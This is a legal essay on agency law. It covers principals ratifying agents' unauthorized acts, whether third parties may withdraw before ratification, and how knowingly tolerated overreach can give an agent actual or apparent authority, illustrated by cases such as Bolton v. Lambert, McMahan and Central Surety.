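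Suppose the manufacturer could have bought the same parts elsewhere for $5,300. If it had to honor the order because the buyer appeared to have authority, it can pay the supplier and claim the extra $900 from the buyer. If it could have sent the parts back but kept them because they were convenient, it has probably lost that claim. The outcome is less clear if the manufacturer keeps the overpriced parts because its production line would otherwise stop. DeMott describes the exception as typically covering losses that the agent's own unauthorized acts have threatened. A shortage that already existed when the buyer placed the order would not obviously qualify.

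French and Belgian law avoid much of this difficulty by letting a principal ratify while expressly reserving its rights against the agent. English law also lets a principal ratify for one purpose but not another. The international model rules for commercial contracts drafted by UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body, do not address this, because their section on agents' authority covers only dealings with third parties.

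### People outside the deal

Ratification can't take away rights that other people acquired before it happened. Section 2313 of the California Civil Code forbids giving an unauthorized act retroactive validity "to the prejudice of third persons" unless they consent. Suppose an employee sells one of the manufacturer's machines without authority, and the owner, unaware of the sale, sells the same machine to a neighbor. The owner can't defeat the neighbor's purchase by ratifying the employee's sale.

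A missed deadline can have the same effect. In *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the commission had 90 days to ask the U.S. Supreme Court to review a judgment against it. It filed two days early but without the permission it needed from the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer before the Court. He gave permission more than 120 days after the deadline. The Court held that this was too late and dismissed the case, reasoning that if he could authorize petitions after the deadline, he could extend a time limit set by Congress.

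An English court reached a similar result in 1896 in a partnership dispute that Tamaki describes. A surviving partner of unsound mind had three months to buy his late partner's share by giving notice. His solicitor gave notice for him in time but without authority. Proper authority came only after the three months had run out, and the judge held that there was no longer a notice anyone could ratify.

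### An option that costs the principal nothing

DeMott compares the power to ratify with an option, which is a right to accept or decline a deal later. If the supplier can't withdraw in the meantime, the manufacturer can watch the market before it decides. If the price of the parts rises to $7,000, it ratifies and saves $800. If the price falls to $5,500, it refuses the order and buys elsewhere for $700 less. If the parts sell for P dollars on the day it decides, the option is worth P − 6,200 or zero, whichever is greater. The supplier must either deliver below the market price or lose the sale, and the manufacturer has paid nothing for the option. If the supplier believes it has a firm order, it may also turn away other customers who won't come back.

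This is worse when the principal can ratify in secret. DeMott points out that a principal that need not announce its ratification may ratify in a way the third party could never prove, and then keep waiting to see whether the deal still suits it.

The supplier may deserve less sympathy if it knew about the $5,000 limit, because it then took the risk that the manufacturer would not approve. DeMott acknowledges this but thinks the principal is still in the better position, since it decides whether to ratify and when to announce its decision. Breckenridge (1940), in *Ratification in North Carolina*, was more willing to blame third parties, who are exposed to this risk because they did not check the agent's authority.

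The option to ratify looks worst in insurance. Breckenridge describes a North Carolina case in which an agent replaced one of a department store's fire policies after the insurer became insolvent. He mailed the store a notice, but it arrived only after a destructive fire. The state supreme court upheld a verdict for the store, reasoning largely that an owner can ratify a policy after a loss. In 1910 an English judge refused to allow ratification of a fire policy once the owner knew of the fire, although marine insurance allowed it. I think the store has the better argument, but only because its agent had arranged the cover before the fire and the insurer had agreed to carry the risk.

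Under section 4.05 of the Restatement, ratification is ineffective if it comes after events that would make it unfair to third parties. English, Scots and South African law require the principal to ratify within a reasonable time. Belgian law sets no time limit, although a long silence may count as ratification.

How long a principal may reasonably take to ratify depends on the circumstances, but Lord Justice Fry set an outer limit in 1890. A London asylum board had invited offers to supply eggs from September 30, 1888. A firm made an offer, and the board wrote on September 22 to accept it but left off the seal that its contracts needed. Two days later the firm withdrew because it had mistaken the price. The board affixed its seal on October 6. Fry held that this was too late, because a principal can never ratify after the date on which the contract was to begin.

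### Whether the supplier can withdraw first

A supplier that can withdraw before the manufacturer decides has an option of its own. English and American law disagree about whether it can.

The English rule comes from *Bolton Partners v. Lambert* (1889). On December 8, 1886, Lambert offered to take a lease of property belonging to Bolton Partners. Scratchley, a director with no authority to commit the company, accepted on December 14. Lambert withdrew on January 13, claiming he had been misled. The company sued, and on January 23 its board confirmed Scratchley's acceptance. The trial judge found that nobody had misled Lambert and ordered him to take the lease. The Court of Appeal agreed. Because the board had ratified the acceptance, the law treated Scratchley as having had authority when he gave it. There had therefore been a contract since December 14, and Lambert had no offer left to withdraw.

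This follows from relation back, and it is fair in some ways. Lambert had asked for the lease and received an acceptance. According to a law review note that Tamaki cites, someone who thinks he has made a contract does not intend his consent to lapse after a while, as he might if he had only made an offer. The rule also stops third parties from using a defect in the agent's authority to escape a bad bargain.

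But Fry complained in his book on specific performance that it leaves the third party with neither a contract nor a way to withdraw. The next year another judge, Mr. Justice North, followed *Bolton* under protest, observing that an offer made to an unauthorized agent is harder to withdraw than one made directly to the principal. Lord Lindley, one of the judges who had decided *Bolton*, said in 1900 that it "presents difficulties". He may have been thinking of cases like one from 1899, in which an agent named Vilmar sold wheat in his principal's name, secretly meaning to keep the profit, to buyers who had refused to deal with him personally. The market fell, and the buyers guessed the truth and refused to go through with the purchase. The principal then ratified at Vilmar's request, and the court held the buyers to the sale.

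English and Canadian judges have limited the rule. A third party can withdraw if the agent accepted "subject to ratification", because both sides then know that nothing is settled. The third party and the agent can also cancel the deal together before the principal ratifies it. The rule otherwise still applies, and Walker (2022) reports that Scotland's Court of Session adopted it in *Gray*, an employment case about an agent who dismissed someone without express authority.

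In the United States the third party can withdraw at any time before ratification. *Authorization By Ratification*, a chapter from an older American textbook on the website Chest of Books, explains that the principal isn't bound until it ratifies, so it would be anomalous to bind only the third party. According to DeMott, a third party can apparently withdraw even if it knew from the start that the agent lacked authority. She accepts that this lets third parties speculate too, but expects the principal to have more opportunities to do so. The American rule seems fairer to me because a principal that wants to keep the deal can protect itself by deciding promptly, while a third party subject to *Bolton* can only wait.

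Under section 177 of the German Civil Code, in the translation published by LawEuro, a third party that would rather keep the deal can demand an answer from the principal. The principal then has two weeks from receiving the demand to ratify, and silence counts as refusal. The principal must give its answer to the third party, and anything it told the agent before the demand loses its effect. An American court could instead treat silence as assent, for example when a manufacturer ignores an anxious supplier. One version of the Principles of European Contract Law also treated a failure to answer as ratification, but a later text changed the rule back.

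Under UNIDROIT (2016), the third party may set a reasonable deadline for ratification. If it neither knew nor should have known that the agent lacked authority, it may also refuse to be bound at any time before the principal ratifies.

### An order on March 1

Suppose a machine operator with no authority to buy anything orders $6,200 of parts in the manufacturer's name on March 1, for delivery in April. The supplier accepts. It assumes that he has authority, although the manufacturer has done nothing to suggest it. On March 10 the supplier writes to the manufacturer to withdraw. On March 12 the owner, who knows all the material facts, ratifies the order and tells the supplier. (If the purchasing agent had placed the order, she might have had apparent authority, and under the American Restatements the manufacturer could then hold the supplier to it without ratifying.)

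Under English law the contract dates from March 1, so the withdrawal fails, as Lambert's did, and the supplier must deliver. This assumes that eleven days is a reasonable time, which seems likely with delivery still weeks away. It also assumes that the order did not say it needed the owner's approval, and that the operator and the supplier had not already agreed to cancel.

Under American law there is no contract, because the supplier withdrew two days before the owner ratified. The result would change if the owner could prove she had approved the order in an internal memo on March 9.

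Under German law, the result depends on whether the supplier knew that the operator lacked authority. It didn't know, so it could withdraw on March 10, and there is no contract. If it had known, it could not have withdrawn, and the owner's ratification on March 12 would have bound it. The two-week deadline doesn't apply in either case because the supplier never demanded an answer. If it had sent a demand on March 10 instead of withdrawing, and the manufacturer had received the demand that day, the owner would have had until March 24 to ratify. Her ratification on March 12 would have been in time, but if she had said nothing by March 24, the order would have counted as refused.

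### The buyer's next order

Ratification authorizes only the act that the principal ratified. Suppose the buyer with the $5,000 limit places one $6,200 order on March 1 and another on March 5, and on March 12 the manufacturer ratifies only the March 1 order. The March 5 order is still unauthorized, even though she placed it after an order that now counts as authorized. When she placed it, the manufacturer had given her no reason to think it wanted her to exceed her limit.

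The limit still applies on March 13, because approving one order does not withdraw the instruction she broke. Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement draws a similar distinction for conduct that would be disloyal without the principal's consent, such as an agent selling her own goods to her principal. The principal may consent to one transaction or to a specified type of transaction, but consent to one sale does not cover every later sale of the same kind.

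## When tolerated acts give the agent actual authority

If a principal knowingly tolerates the same kind of overreach often enough, the agent can acquire actual authority to repeat it, even if nobody told her that her limit had changed. When the manufacturer ratifies one $6,200 order, its buyer's $5,000 limit doesn't change. But if she keeps exceeding the limit, and her manager keeps reading the invoices and paying them without comment, it eventually becomes hard to believe that the manufacturer still wants her to stop at $5,000.

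### One act and a series

Section 43 of the first Restatement, which the second Restatement kept, has one rule for a single act and another for repeated acts. The Arkansas Supreme Court quotes both in *Central Surety & Insurance v. O. & S. Wholesale Co* (1937). If the agent's instructions might reasonably include a particular act, the principal's acquiescence in it indicates that the agent had authority all along. If they clearly did not include it, acquiescence indicates "affirmance", or acceptance of the act afterwards. Acquiescence in a series of acts "indicates authorization to perform similar acts in the future."

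Suppose the manager had told the buyer to keep her orders to "about $5,000". If the manufacturer then paid a $5,400 invoice, the payment would suggest that the order was within her instructions from the start. If the manager had said "never more than $5,000", the same payment would show only that the manufacturer had accepted that one order. It would take more such payments to provide much evidence that she had authority to exceed the limit on her next order.

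DeMott's distinction between two kinds of consent helps explain this. A principal may consent in general terms to whatever its agent does on its behalf, without approving each dealing. Ratification, by contrast, requires assent to a particular act, so it cannot give the agent authority to place later orders. A series of tolerated acts can support that authority because a court may infer from the series that the principal gave general consent.

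DeMott quotes comment e to section 2.02 of the third Restatement, under which a principal's knowing acquiescence in "prior similar actions" is relevant to whether the agent reasonably understood what her principal wanted. "Relevant" is weaker than section 43's "indicates", and the comment does not mention a series. A judge can therefore give some weight to a single tolerated act, although it will seldom deserve much. The test under comment e is also what the agent could reasonably make of the principal's conduct, rather than what that conduct indicates, as under section 43.

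### How tolerance becomes permission

Under Section 2.02, as reprinted by Open Casebook, actual authority depends on the agent's understanding "when the agent determines how to act". Anything that widens the buyer's authority must therefore happen before she places the order.

When the manager learns that the buyer has gone over the limit, she would normally object, since she set the limit and can easily say something when the invoice arrives. Instead she pays it and says nothing, and in those circumstances her silence is a manifestation. The buyer knows that the manager reads the invoices, so after several payments she has good reason to think that the manager does not mind orders somewhat above $5,000. The buyer then has actual authority to place the next such order, because she believes that the manufacturer wants her to place it and the manager's conduct has made that belief reasonable.

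The buyer would not gain actual authority if she thought that nobody checked the invoices. She could then infer nothing from the payments about what the manager wanted, and would believe only that she was getting away with her purchases. But the manager's private annoyance would not prevent her from gaining authority unless she knew or should have known of it.

The New York State Bar Association's draft *Jury Instructions* (2016) also connects acquiescence with the agent's belief. Under the draft, circumstances that reasonably lead an agent to believe she has authority can create implied actual authority, and the principal's acquiescence in her acts may show it. But the principal's conduct must demonstrate an intent to give authority, which would be harder to prove if the manager never got around to objecting. The draft partly resolves this tension by letting jurors consider conduct that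 the principal should have known would encourage the agent to act.

### Twenty-seven years of collections

The Tenth Circuit's *Kansas Educational Ass'n, Etc. v. McMahan* (1935) is a useful case because the person who dealt with the agent knew nothing about the principal. The Kansas Educational Association invested money for Methodist churches and colleges by buying mortgage loans from the Pittsburg Mortgage Investment Company. McMahan had acquired land subject to one of these mortgages, which secured notes for $500 and $5,000. In January 1924 he paid the investment company both notes in full. The company credited the association in its books but never sent it the money, and apparently went on paying it interest until 1929. When the company defaulted, the association tried to foreclose on the land.

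McMahan could not rely on apparent authority, because he had not heard of the association until 1931, so he needed to show that the investment company had actual authority to take his money. He could show this for the $500 note with a letter in which the association asked the company to "look after the renewal or payment" of it. He had no such letter for the $5,000 note, which was not due for another four years.

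The court then looked at how the two organizations had behaved. For 27 years the investment company had collected all the principal and interest on the association's loans, which at one point totaled $250,000. The association had never contacted a borrower or protested. Its treasurer admitted all this but said the company had been collecting as the borrowers' agent. The court treated this as a mistake of law. The Tenth Circuit called acquiescence over a period of time "perhaps the most satisfactory indirect proof of actual authority" and quoted the rule on a series of acts from section 43. The court in a later case, *Federal Land Bank of Omaha v. Sullivan*, cited *McMahan* for the proposition that acquiescence can create actual authority.

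Proving authority is different from creating it, though. The head of the investment company testified that both sides had agreed the company would collect everything, so the long practice could be evidence of an unwritten agreement. The manufacturer's buyer has no such agreement to prove, because her instructions were the opposite. She needs the payments to count as new permission.

The English Court of Appeal's decision in *Hely-Hutchinson v. Brayhead* (1967) is closer to her situation. Brayhead's chairman acted as its managing director, although the board had never appointed him as one. He would commit the company to a contract and tell the board afterwards, and the other directors acquiesced. The court held that he had actual authority, which it inferred from the board's conduct. His position as chairman would not have been enough by itself. The acquiescence had a very broad effect because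 the directors had let him do a whole job, with its usual powers, whereas the manager who pays a few parts invoices has tolerated something much narrower.

### The principal has to know

Agents who rely on a long practice sometimes cannot show that their principals knew about it. John Holman, the agent in *Central Surety*, sold insurance in Texarkana through L. B. Leigh & Company, which represented several insurers, including Central Surety. Central Surety had given him a power of attorney to sign certain bonds for public officials and court proceedings. The power of attorney expressly limited his authority to what it listed, and it did not cover fidelity bonds, which insure an employer against theft by an employee. If a customer wanted a fidelity bond, Holman was supposed to send Leigh an application.

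In November 1935 Roy Waldberg applied for a job with O. & S. Wholesale, which required him to get such a bond. Holman took the application and told the company that it was insured from that day. Waldberg worked for a week as a collector and disappeared with several hundred dollars and the company's car. Leigh's letter refusing the bond reached Holman just after the company had told him of the theft.

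Holman said he had been giving employers this kind of temporary cover, known as a binder, for ten years and nobody had ever told him to stop. That would have been a strong case under section 43 if Leigh had known. The trial judge found for the wholesale company, but the Arkansas Supreme Court, while accepting the rule, reversed because there was almost no evidence that Leigh knew. Holman could identify only three fidelity bonds he had originated for Central Surety, and Leigh's side testified that it had not known of binders on any of them. Asked whether he had ever told Leigh, Holman said he "might have 'phoned them", and he refused to search his files for a letter that would have proved it.

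The only fidelity binder Leigh clearly knew about was for a different insurer. Holman mentioned it in a letter dated December 4, nearly a month after he promised to cover Waldberg. Even if the binder had been for Central Surety, Leigh's failure to object in December could not have given Holman any reason in November to think he had authority.

The court distinguished an earlier Arkansas case, *Fireman's Fund Insurance Company v. Leftwich*, in which the insurer did know. For years a local agent had promised customers that their fire insurance would start on the day they applied, and the insurer had accepted many contracts made this way. In October 1934 he made the same promise to the owner of 200 bales of cotton, and fire destroyed the cotton before anyone delivered the policy. The insurer argued that the agent had no authority to start the cover so early, but it lost because it had known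 about the practice and gone along with it.

One officer's knowledge of an agent's acts may be enough for a court to find that the company tolerated them. In *Fort Dodge Creamery v. Com. State Bank* (Iowa Ct. App. 1987), a farm manager named Byron DeWall endorsed checks payable to three companies he worked for and deposited them in his own management account. The companies sued the bank that had accepted the checks. But Robert Loomis, an officer of all three, had known about the practice since at least August 1983, when he endorsed a check written on DeWall's account to one of the companies. The court attributed Loomis's knowledge to the companies, noted that they had not repudiated similar transactions, and upheld a finding that DeWall had implied authority.

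The companies' case was already difficult because DeWall's written contract required him to collect the proceeds of grain sales, keep his percentage and send on the rest, which he could hardly do without cashing the checks. The companies claimed that they had orally agreed otherwise, but the parties had followed the written procedure for much of the time. The case is therefore weaker support for an agent like the buyer, whose only written or spoken instruction forbade what she did.

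It may also matter whether the principal realizes that the agent has exceeded her authority. In the Bombay High Court's *T.R. Pratt (Bombay) Ltd. vs E.D. Sassoon And Co. Ltd. And Anr* (1935), the directors of a motor company needed approval from a general meeting to let its debts exceed its issued share capital of 500,000 rupees. Figures from the later Privy Council appeal, *T.R. Pratt (Bombay) Limited vs M.T. Limited* (1938), show that the company owed its main lender over 1.2 million rupees in 1921 and stayed above the limit until 1929. Every year, the shareholders passed balance sheets that showed the debt.

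Justice Kania, the trial judge, held that the shareholders had not ratified the excess because nobody had shown that they knew of it. The lender could still recover its money because the company had received the loans and used them in its business. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for India, upheld the lender's claim for similar reasons. Although the shareholders had for years approved accounts that disclosed the debt, their approval had not authorized the directors to borrow that much.

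Kania also quoted a judge in an English case of 1879, *Marzetti's Case*, who found no ratification where shareholders had passed a balance sheet that included an unauthorized expense in a larger item. These decisions are about ratifying past acts, but they also matter to a series of acts, because a principal that has not knowingly accepted any of the earlier ones can hardly have shown that it wants more of them. If the purchasing manager approves a monthly total of $40,000 for parts without seeing the separate invoices, she does not learn that one order came to $6,200. If she reads the invoices but the owner set the buyer's limit without telling her, her payments show only that she thought the parts were worth the price.

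### How often, and how close together

In the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Brientnall v. Peters* (1934), the principal did know about the agent's earlier acts, but the evidence about them was too vague. A man named Hetrick had placed mortgage loans for the plaintiff and collected the interest over about twelve years. The defendant needed to show that he also had authority to collect loan principal, and relied on the plaintiff's admission that "in some cases" she had accepted principal he collected from other borrowers.

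The court held that this was not enough. The acts must be "so repeated and so connected in point of time" that an observer could reasonably infer authority from them, but nobody had said how many collections there were or when they took place. There might have been two dozen, or only two separated by ten or twelve years. The defendant had the burden of proof, so the gap in the evidence counted against her.

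No court in these cases set a minimum number of tolerated acts. A single instance was "far from" a series in *Central Surety*, and 27 years of uninterrupted collections was powerful evidence in *McMahan*. Most workplaces fall between the two. The number of acts also means little unless we know how many chances the principal had to object. Four tolerated overruns in five orders are stronger evidence of authority than four in two hundred, especially if the manager complained about some of the other 196 orders.

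One ratification is weak evidence of authority to repeat the act, because a principal may accept an act without wanting another like it. The manager may need the parts by Monday, think that returning them would cost more than the extra $1,200, or have decided to overlook the order just once.

Repetition makes such explanations less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a manager who still wanted the limit kept would pay an excessive invoice without comment half the time. The buyer could infer very little from one silent payment. Six in a row would happen only once in 64 times if each payment were independent of the others. They rarely are independent, since a manager who dislikes awkward conversations will probably avoid all six, so six silent payments are weaker evidence than that figure implies, though still much stronger than one.

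### Acts of the same kind

The principal must have tolerated unauthorized acts like the one in dispute. Hetrick's twelve years of collecting interest did not help to show that he could collect the loan principal, because a lender may be happy to have someone bring her small regular payments without trusting him with the whole loan. In *Central Surety*, Holman pointed to a bond he had signed for a member of a city board. But his power of attorney expressly allowed him to sign bonds for public officials, so Central Surety did not tolerate an unauthorized act by accepting that bond.

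The size of the tolerated acts matters as well as their type. In *Hot Stuff, Inc. v. Kinko's Graphic Corp., Inc.* (Arkansas Court of Appeals, 1995), Benny Turner promoted entertainment at Juanita's, a Little Rock restaurant. Once or twice a week he ordered tickets or advertisements from a Kinko's print shop and charged them to the account of Hot Stuff, the company behind the restaurant. The largest of these orders was for $140. In August 1992 he ordered $23,000 worth of programs for a music festival and asked whether he could charge them to "our account". The festival belonged to a separate nonprofit organization, although Hot Stuff's chief executive, Mark Abernathy, had come up with the idea and helped run it. The print shop's manager told his employee to check with Abernathy, but there is no sign that she did.

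The majority upheld the trial judge's finding that Turner had authority, asking only whether the judge had clearly made a mistake. It cited section 43, but only the part about acquiescence in conduct that the agent's existing authority might reasonably include. Judge Robbins thought the trial judge had clearly made a mistake, because Turner had permission to charge printing for the restaurant and nothing showed that this permission extended to the festival. Robbins added that Turner's own orders had averaged about $20 and never exceeded $75.

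Robbins is more persuasive on this point. The festival order was more than 160 times the size of the largest previous one, and it was for a different organization. Paying for a $20 batch of tickets is no evidence that the restaurant company would pay for a festival's programs. Robbins still agreed that Hot Stuff had to pay, because Abernathy and Turner had found out about the charge and decided to sell the programs anyway. In his view, the company ratified this order but had never authorized orders of that kind.

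### What the principal has said since

A principal can also stop a practice from turning into permission by contradicting it. Central Surety renewed Holman's power of attorney at the end of 1934 with the same limits. Even if he had thought until then that the insurer did not care about those limits, the renewal should have made him doubt it. The court relied on the document, which it read as clearly denying the authority he claimed.

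When a principal gives an instruction and then tolerates repeated departures from it, the later conduct may show that the instruction should no longer be taken literally. But if the principal then repeats the instruction, the agent can no longer rely on the earlier tolerance. Under section 42 of the second Restatement, as *Hot Stuff* summarizes it, the interpretation that the parties have acted upon can settle an ambiguous authorization, but a number that the manager restated yesterday is not very ambiguous.

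How much a contradiction matters depends on what the principal did and how the agent would understand it. A personal message to the buyer is hard to misread. An annual email reminding all staff to follow company policy is less clear, particularly if the manager has paid her excessive invoices after several earlier versions of the same email. An objection to one order may even suggest that its size was acceptable if the reason given is specific to that order, such as a bad price.

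### A limit that takes a vote to raise

Sometimes the principal has set both a limit on the agent's authority and a procedure for changing it. The Privy Council considered such a limit in *Irvine v. Union Bank of Australia*, an appeal from Rangoon dated March 10, 1877 in the University of Exeter's *Catalogue of Privy Council Papers*. Under the company's articles of association, its directors could not owe more than half its paid-up capital at any one time, an amount that never exceeded £8,550. The shareholders could extend the directors' powers, but only with half of *all* the shareholders' votes, at a general meeting called for the purpose.

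According to the Bombay High Court in *T.R. Pratt*, the directors obtained letters of credit from the bank for £10,000 in 1867 and £5,000 in 1868. The shareholders approved the report that disclosed them. In 1869 the directors renewed the larger letter and obtained another for £5,000, to which the shareholders never agreed. The bank later advanced £15,000 under the two letters and claimed a mortgage over the company's property for everything it was owed. Irvine, who had since bought the property at auction, argued that the mortgage could not exceed the directors' borrowing limit.

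The Privy Council agreed with him and allowed the bank a charge on the property for £8,550 plus interest. The bank could have read the limit in the articles, and nobody claimed that the shareholders had ever voted to extend it. The judges said, however, that a majority of the shareholders *present* at an extraordinary meeting, called for that purpose with proper notice, could ratify an act the directors had already done beyond their authority. They thought an ordinary half-yearly meeting might also be able to do so if a report had clearly warned the shareholders what they were approving.

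The two thresholds can differ widely. If a company's shareholders have 100 votes and holders of 30 attend the meeting, 16 votes can ratify one excessive loan, but raising the limit for future loans takes 50. *Irvine* did not involve a long run of knowingly ratified loans, so it does not settle what effect such a run would have. But if a majority at a poorly attended meeting could raise the limit by repeatedly ratifying excessive loans, the requirement of half of all the votes would give absent shareholders little protection.

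The buyer's limit is easier to change, at least if her manager set it and is free to relax it. Suppose instead that the board sets every buyer's limit by resolution and lets the manager approve individual exceptions. If the buyer knows this, a run of paid invoices gives her much less reason to think that the limit has changed, because the person paying them has no power to change it. (Rules that require written authority create a similar difficulty.)

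### Whether the rule rewards overreach

It can seem perverse that an agent gains authority by ignoring its limits. If a company tolerates a buyer's repeated orders above her $5,000 limit, she ends up with a higher one, while a colleague who obeyed the same limit is still bound by it.

On the usual view, the colleague gains authority by overreaching only if a principal that knew what she was doing, and could have objected, repeatedly chose not to. By his own account, Holman had acted for years on his own idea of his powers, but he gained no authority because he could not show that Leigh knew. An agent who hides her excesses gains none either. Nor can she rely on silence that she knows is reluctant. If a manager has told her that he hates these orders but cannot face another argument, for example, she does not believe that he wants her to continue.

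The answer is less satisfying when objecting is difficult. A manager who handles hundreds of invoices a month may notice an overrun and mean to raise it later. Still, the manager can prevent the problem by sending a one-sentence objection with the payment, which need not interfere with the order. That burden is small compared with the harm the opposite rule would allow. If tolerance never counted, the insurer in *Leftwich* could have kept selling insurance that started at once, then denied its agent's authority as soon as a customer's cotton burned. The manufacturer could accept every excessive order while prices were rising, reject the first one after they fell, and perhaps sue its buyer for doing what it had accepted all year.

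An agent could still try to raise her own limit in small, similar steps, ordering $5,800 of parts, then $6,500, then $7,200. But the trend alone gives her no authority to place an order larger than any the manager has accepted, so the manufacturer can stop the increases at any step. The danger is mostly to managers who compare each invoice only with the previous one and never with the limit.

### A seventh order

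Suppose the buyer places six orders for routine production parts over four months, for $5,800, $6,100, $5,900, $6,500, $6,200 and $6,400. The purchasing manager, who set the $5,000 limit and has the power to change it, reads each invoice and pays it without comment. The buyer knows she reads them.

The buyer then places a seventh order, for $6,300 of the same parts, and she probably has actual authority to do so. The order is within the range the manager has accepted, and the manager has said nothing to suggest she minded the earlier ones. Six orders in four months are a short record compared with the 27 years in *McMahan*, but the Pennsylvania judges were worried about acts that might have been years apart, and these orders came about three weeks apart. The manufacturer's best argument would be that the manager paid each time only because the production line needed the parts. That plausibly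 explains one or two payments, but by the sixth, a manager who still cared about the limit would probably have mentioned it.

This means that the manufacturer must pay for the seventh order and cannot recover the extra $1,300 from the buyer on the ground that she exceeded her authority. The supplier does not need to know about the first six orders. McMahan had never heard of the association when he paid off his mortgage, and a supplier dealing with the manufacturer for the first time could rely on the buyer's actual authority in the same way. (What a supplier may assume after seeing the payments itself is a question of apparent authority.)

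The six payments do not authorize a seventh order for $19,000, which is almost three times the largest order the manager has accepted and nearly four times the official limit of $5,000. Her silence about the smaller orders suggests that she treats the limit as approximate, not that she has stopped caring how much the buyer spends. The buyer could more plausibly defend an order of $6,700, but one of $8,000 would be doubtful. A $6,300 order for office furniture would also be doubtful, since a manager may be relaxed about parts that keep the factory running and strict about everything else.

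Now suppose that the manager pays the sixth invoice and writes to the buyer, "Please remember that your limit is $5,000." The next day the buyer orders another $6,300 of parts. She has no actual authority for this order, because she can no longer reasonably believe that the manager wants her to place such orders. The reminder does not affect the six orders that the manufacturer has already accepted. If the buyer had placed the seventh order before she received the reminder, it would bind the manufacturer, because she would have had authority when she placed it.

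The manager can also undo her reminder. If she goes back to paying $6,300 invoices without comment, the buyer may eventually have grounds to think the limit has lapsed again. That should take more payments than before, because the buyer now has recent written evidence that the manager cares about the limit.

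## When tolerated acts let third parties rely on the agent

A manager who reminds her buyer in writing of the $5,000 limit takes away whatever actual authority the six paid invoices had given the buyer. But the supplier doesn't see the reminder, and apparent authority depends on what the supplier reasonably believes. If the manufacturer has already paid the supplier for six orders over the limit, the supplier may be able to hold the manufacturer to a seventh. Under comment b to section 3.03 of the third Restatement, a principal can create apparent authority through inaction that gives a third party reason to believe the principal intentionally acquiesces in what the agent does.

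Suppliers that have never heard of the limit seldom need this rule, because they can rely on the buyer's job title for any ordinary order. Past dealings matter more when the supplier knows about the limit, or when an order goes beyond what people in that job usually do. Suppose the manufacturer sent its two regular parts suppliers a letter in January saying that its buyer could not order more than $5,000 of parts at a time. The first supplier then filled all six of her larger orders, for between $5,800 and $6,500, and the manufacturer paid in full each time. The second supplier didn't receive any of these orders or hear about them.

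### What the third party saw

The first supplier can argue that the payments led it to think the limit no longer applied, but the second cannot because it did not know about them. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), Justice Isaacs quoted Lord Lindley's warning that "holding out to the world" is a loose expression. A principal must hold the agent out to the particular person who claims to have relied on the holding out, or do so publicly enough that one can infer this person knew. A supplier might therefore rely on a practice that is common knowledge in the trade, but not on old invoices its lawyers discover during the lawsuit.

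The belief must still come from the manufacturer's conduct, and under the Ninth Circuit's model instruction the agent's acts alone are never enough. If the buyer tells the second supplier that nobody enforces her limit any more, the supplier has only her statement to rely on. But if she says so at a meeting and the purchasing manager, sitting next to her, doesn't object, the supplier can reasonably treat the manager's silence as confirmation.

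### The land agent who kept the payments

*Bronson's Executor v. Chappell*, a U.S. Supreme Court case from the December 1870 term, is an early American example of this kind of reliance. Frederick Bronson of New York was selling a large amount of land in Wisconsin through William Bostwick, who lived in Galena. In March 1865 E. and J. Chappell bought a tract. They paid Bostwick $1,500 and gave a mortgage for the balance, with a bond that required them to pay Bronson in New York City. But they paid the next two installments to Bostwick, $825.36 in December and $980 the following February, and took his receipts. Bostwick became insolvent in December 1866 without having passed on the money. Bronson demanded that the Chappells pay again, and when they refused he sued to foreclose.

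Bronson could cite the bond and a note at the foot of the contract he had first drafted for the sale. The note authorized Bostwick to receive the first payment and directed that all later payments go to Bronson in New York. The Chappells had asked for a deed and mortgage instead of that contract. But Bronson had explained the purpose of such notes five years earlier. On February 9, 1860, after seeing one on another buyer's contract, Bostwick wrote in some distress to ask whether Bronson meant to end his agency. Bronson replied on the 15th that he had added the note to defeat buyers' claims that, if the agent accepted their money, they no longer had to pay in New York or cover "exchange", the cost of transferring the money there.

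Justice Swayne read this reply as an admission that Bostwick could collect later payments as long as the buyer covered exchange, which the Chappells had done. The other letters supported that reading. Bronson had written Bostwick 34 letters between 1855 and 1865, and 14 of them authorized him to collect money other than first payments or acknowledged that he had sent it on. While Bronson was in Europe, his attorney wrote 21 more, 12 of which acknowledged collections. None of the letters contained a complaint that Bostwick had exceeded his authority. Bostwick had also advertised himself for twelve or fourteen years as the agent for the Bronson lands.

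The Court ruled for the Chappells on two grounds. It held that Bostwick had actual authority to take the payments, and that even if he had not, the business Bronson had authorized or knowingly tolerated justified the Chappells' belief that he did. Swayne also wrote that if an agent has transacted some kinds of business, others may infer that he can transact similar business in future "until notice of revocation or disclaimer is brought home to those whose interests are ..."

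The Court had better evidence for the first ground than for the second. The letters show what Bronson wanted, but they were private, and Swayne did not say in his opinion that the Chappells had read them or knew how other buyers paid. The Chappells did know that Bostwick had negotiated their purchase and accepted the first payment, and they may have seen his advertisements. But those were Bostwick's own claims, so they count against Bronson only if he knew of them and let them stand. That seems likely after so many years, but Swayne cited no direct proof. Under Lord Lindley's test, a court would want to know more about what the Chappells had seen.

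### Letting someone do a job

As with actual authority, letting someone fill a whole role has a broader effect than tolerating a few similar acts. In the English Court of Appeal's *Freeman & Lockyer v. Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director named Kapoor managed a company's estate and hired architects to draw up plans. When the development collapsed, the company refused to pay them. It had never appointed Kapoor managing director, but its board knew he was acting as one and had acquiesced. The court held that the company owed the fees. The architects did not need to show that he had hired other architects before, because hiring them was a normal part of a managing director's job.

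Lord Justice Diplock set out what an outsider in the architects' position must prove. People with actual authority to manage the company's business must have represented that the agent had authority to make this kind of contract. That representation must have induced the outsider to make the contract. The company's constitution must not have prevented the company from making such a contract or delegating the power to make one. Diplock thought that principals most often make the representation through conduct, by allowing the agent to act in their business.

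The directors could acquiesce without holding a valid meeting. In an extract of the judgment reposted on the website Tax Management India, the judge noted that the resolutions from an April 1959 meeting could have no legal effect because only three board members had been present. He still found the minutes valuable as evidence of what was happening and what the people involved had in mind.

Acts that the principal privately approved can create the same appearance of authority as tolerated overreach, since an outsider cannot tell the two apart. In the United States Court of Claims' *American Anchor & Chain Corporation v. United States* (1964), a small company had put a works manager named Landauer in charge of its only plant. He could sign government contracts only with the approval of a vice-president at an office some sixty miles away. In September 1956 the company received two Navy contracts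 on bids that he had signed without proof of that approval. The company shipped late, so the government bought the goods elsewhere and withheld the extra $9,893.32 it had to pay.

The court held the company to both contracts. Landauer had signed four bids to the same naval office that year. All four looked alike, and the company admitted approving two of them. Over about ten months the Navy had some fifteen contacts with the company, all through him. The court said the company had kept its limits on his authority well hidden.

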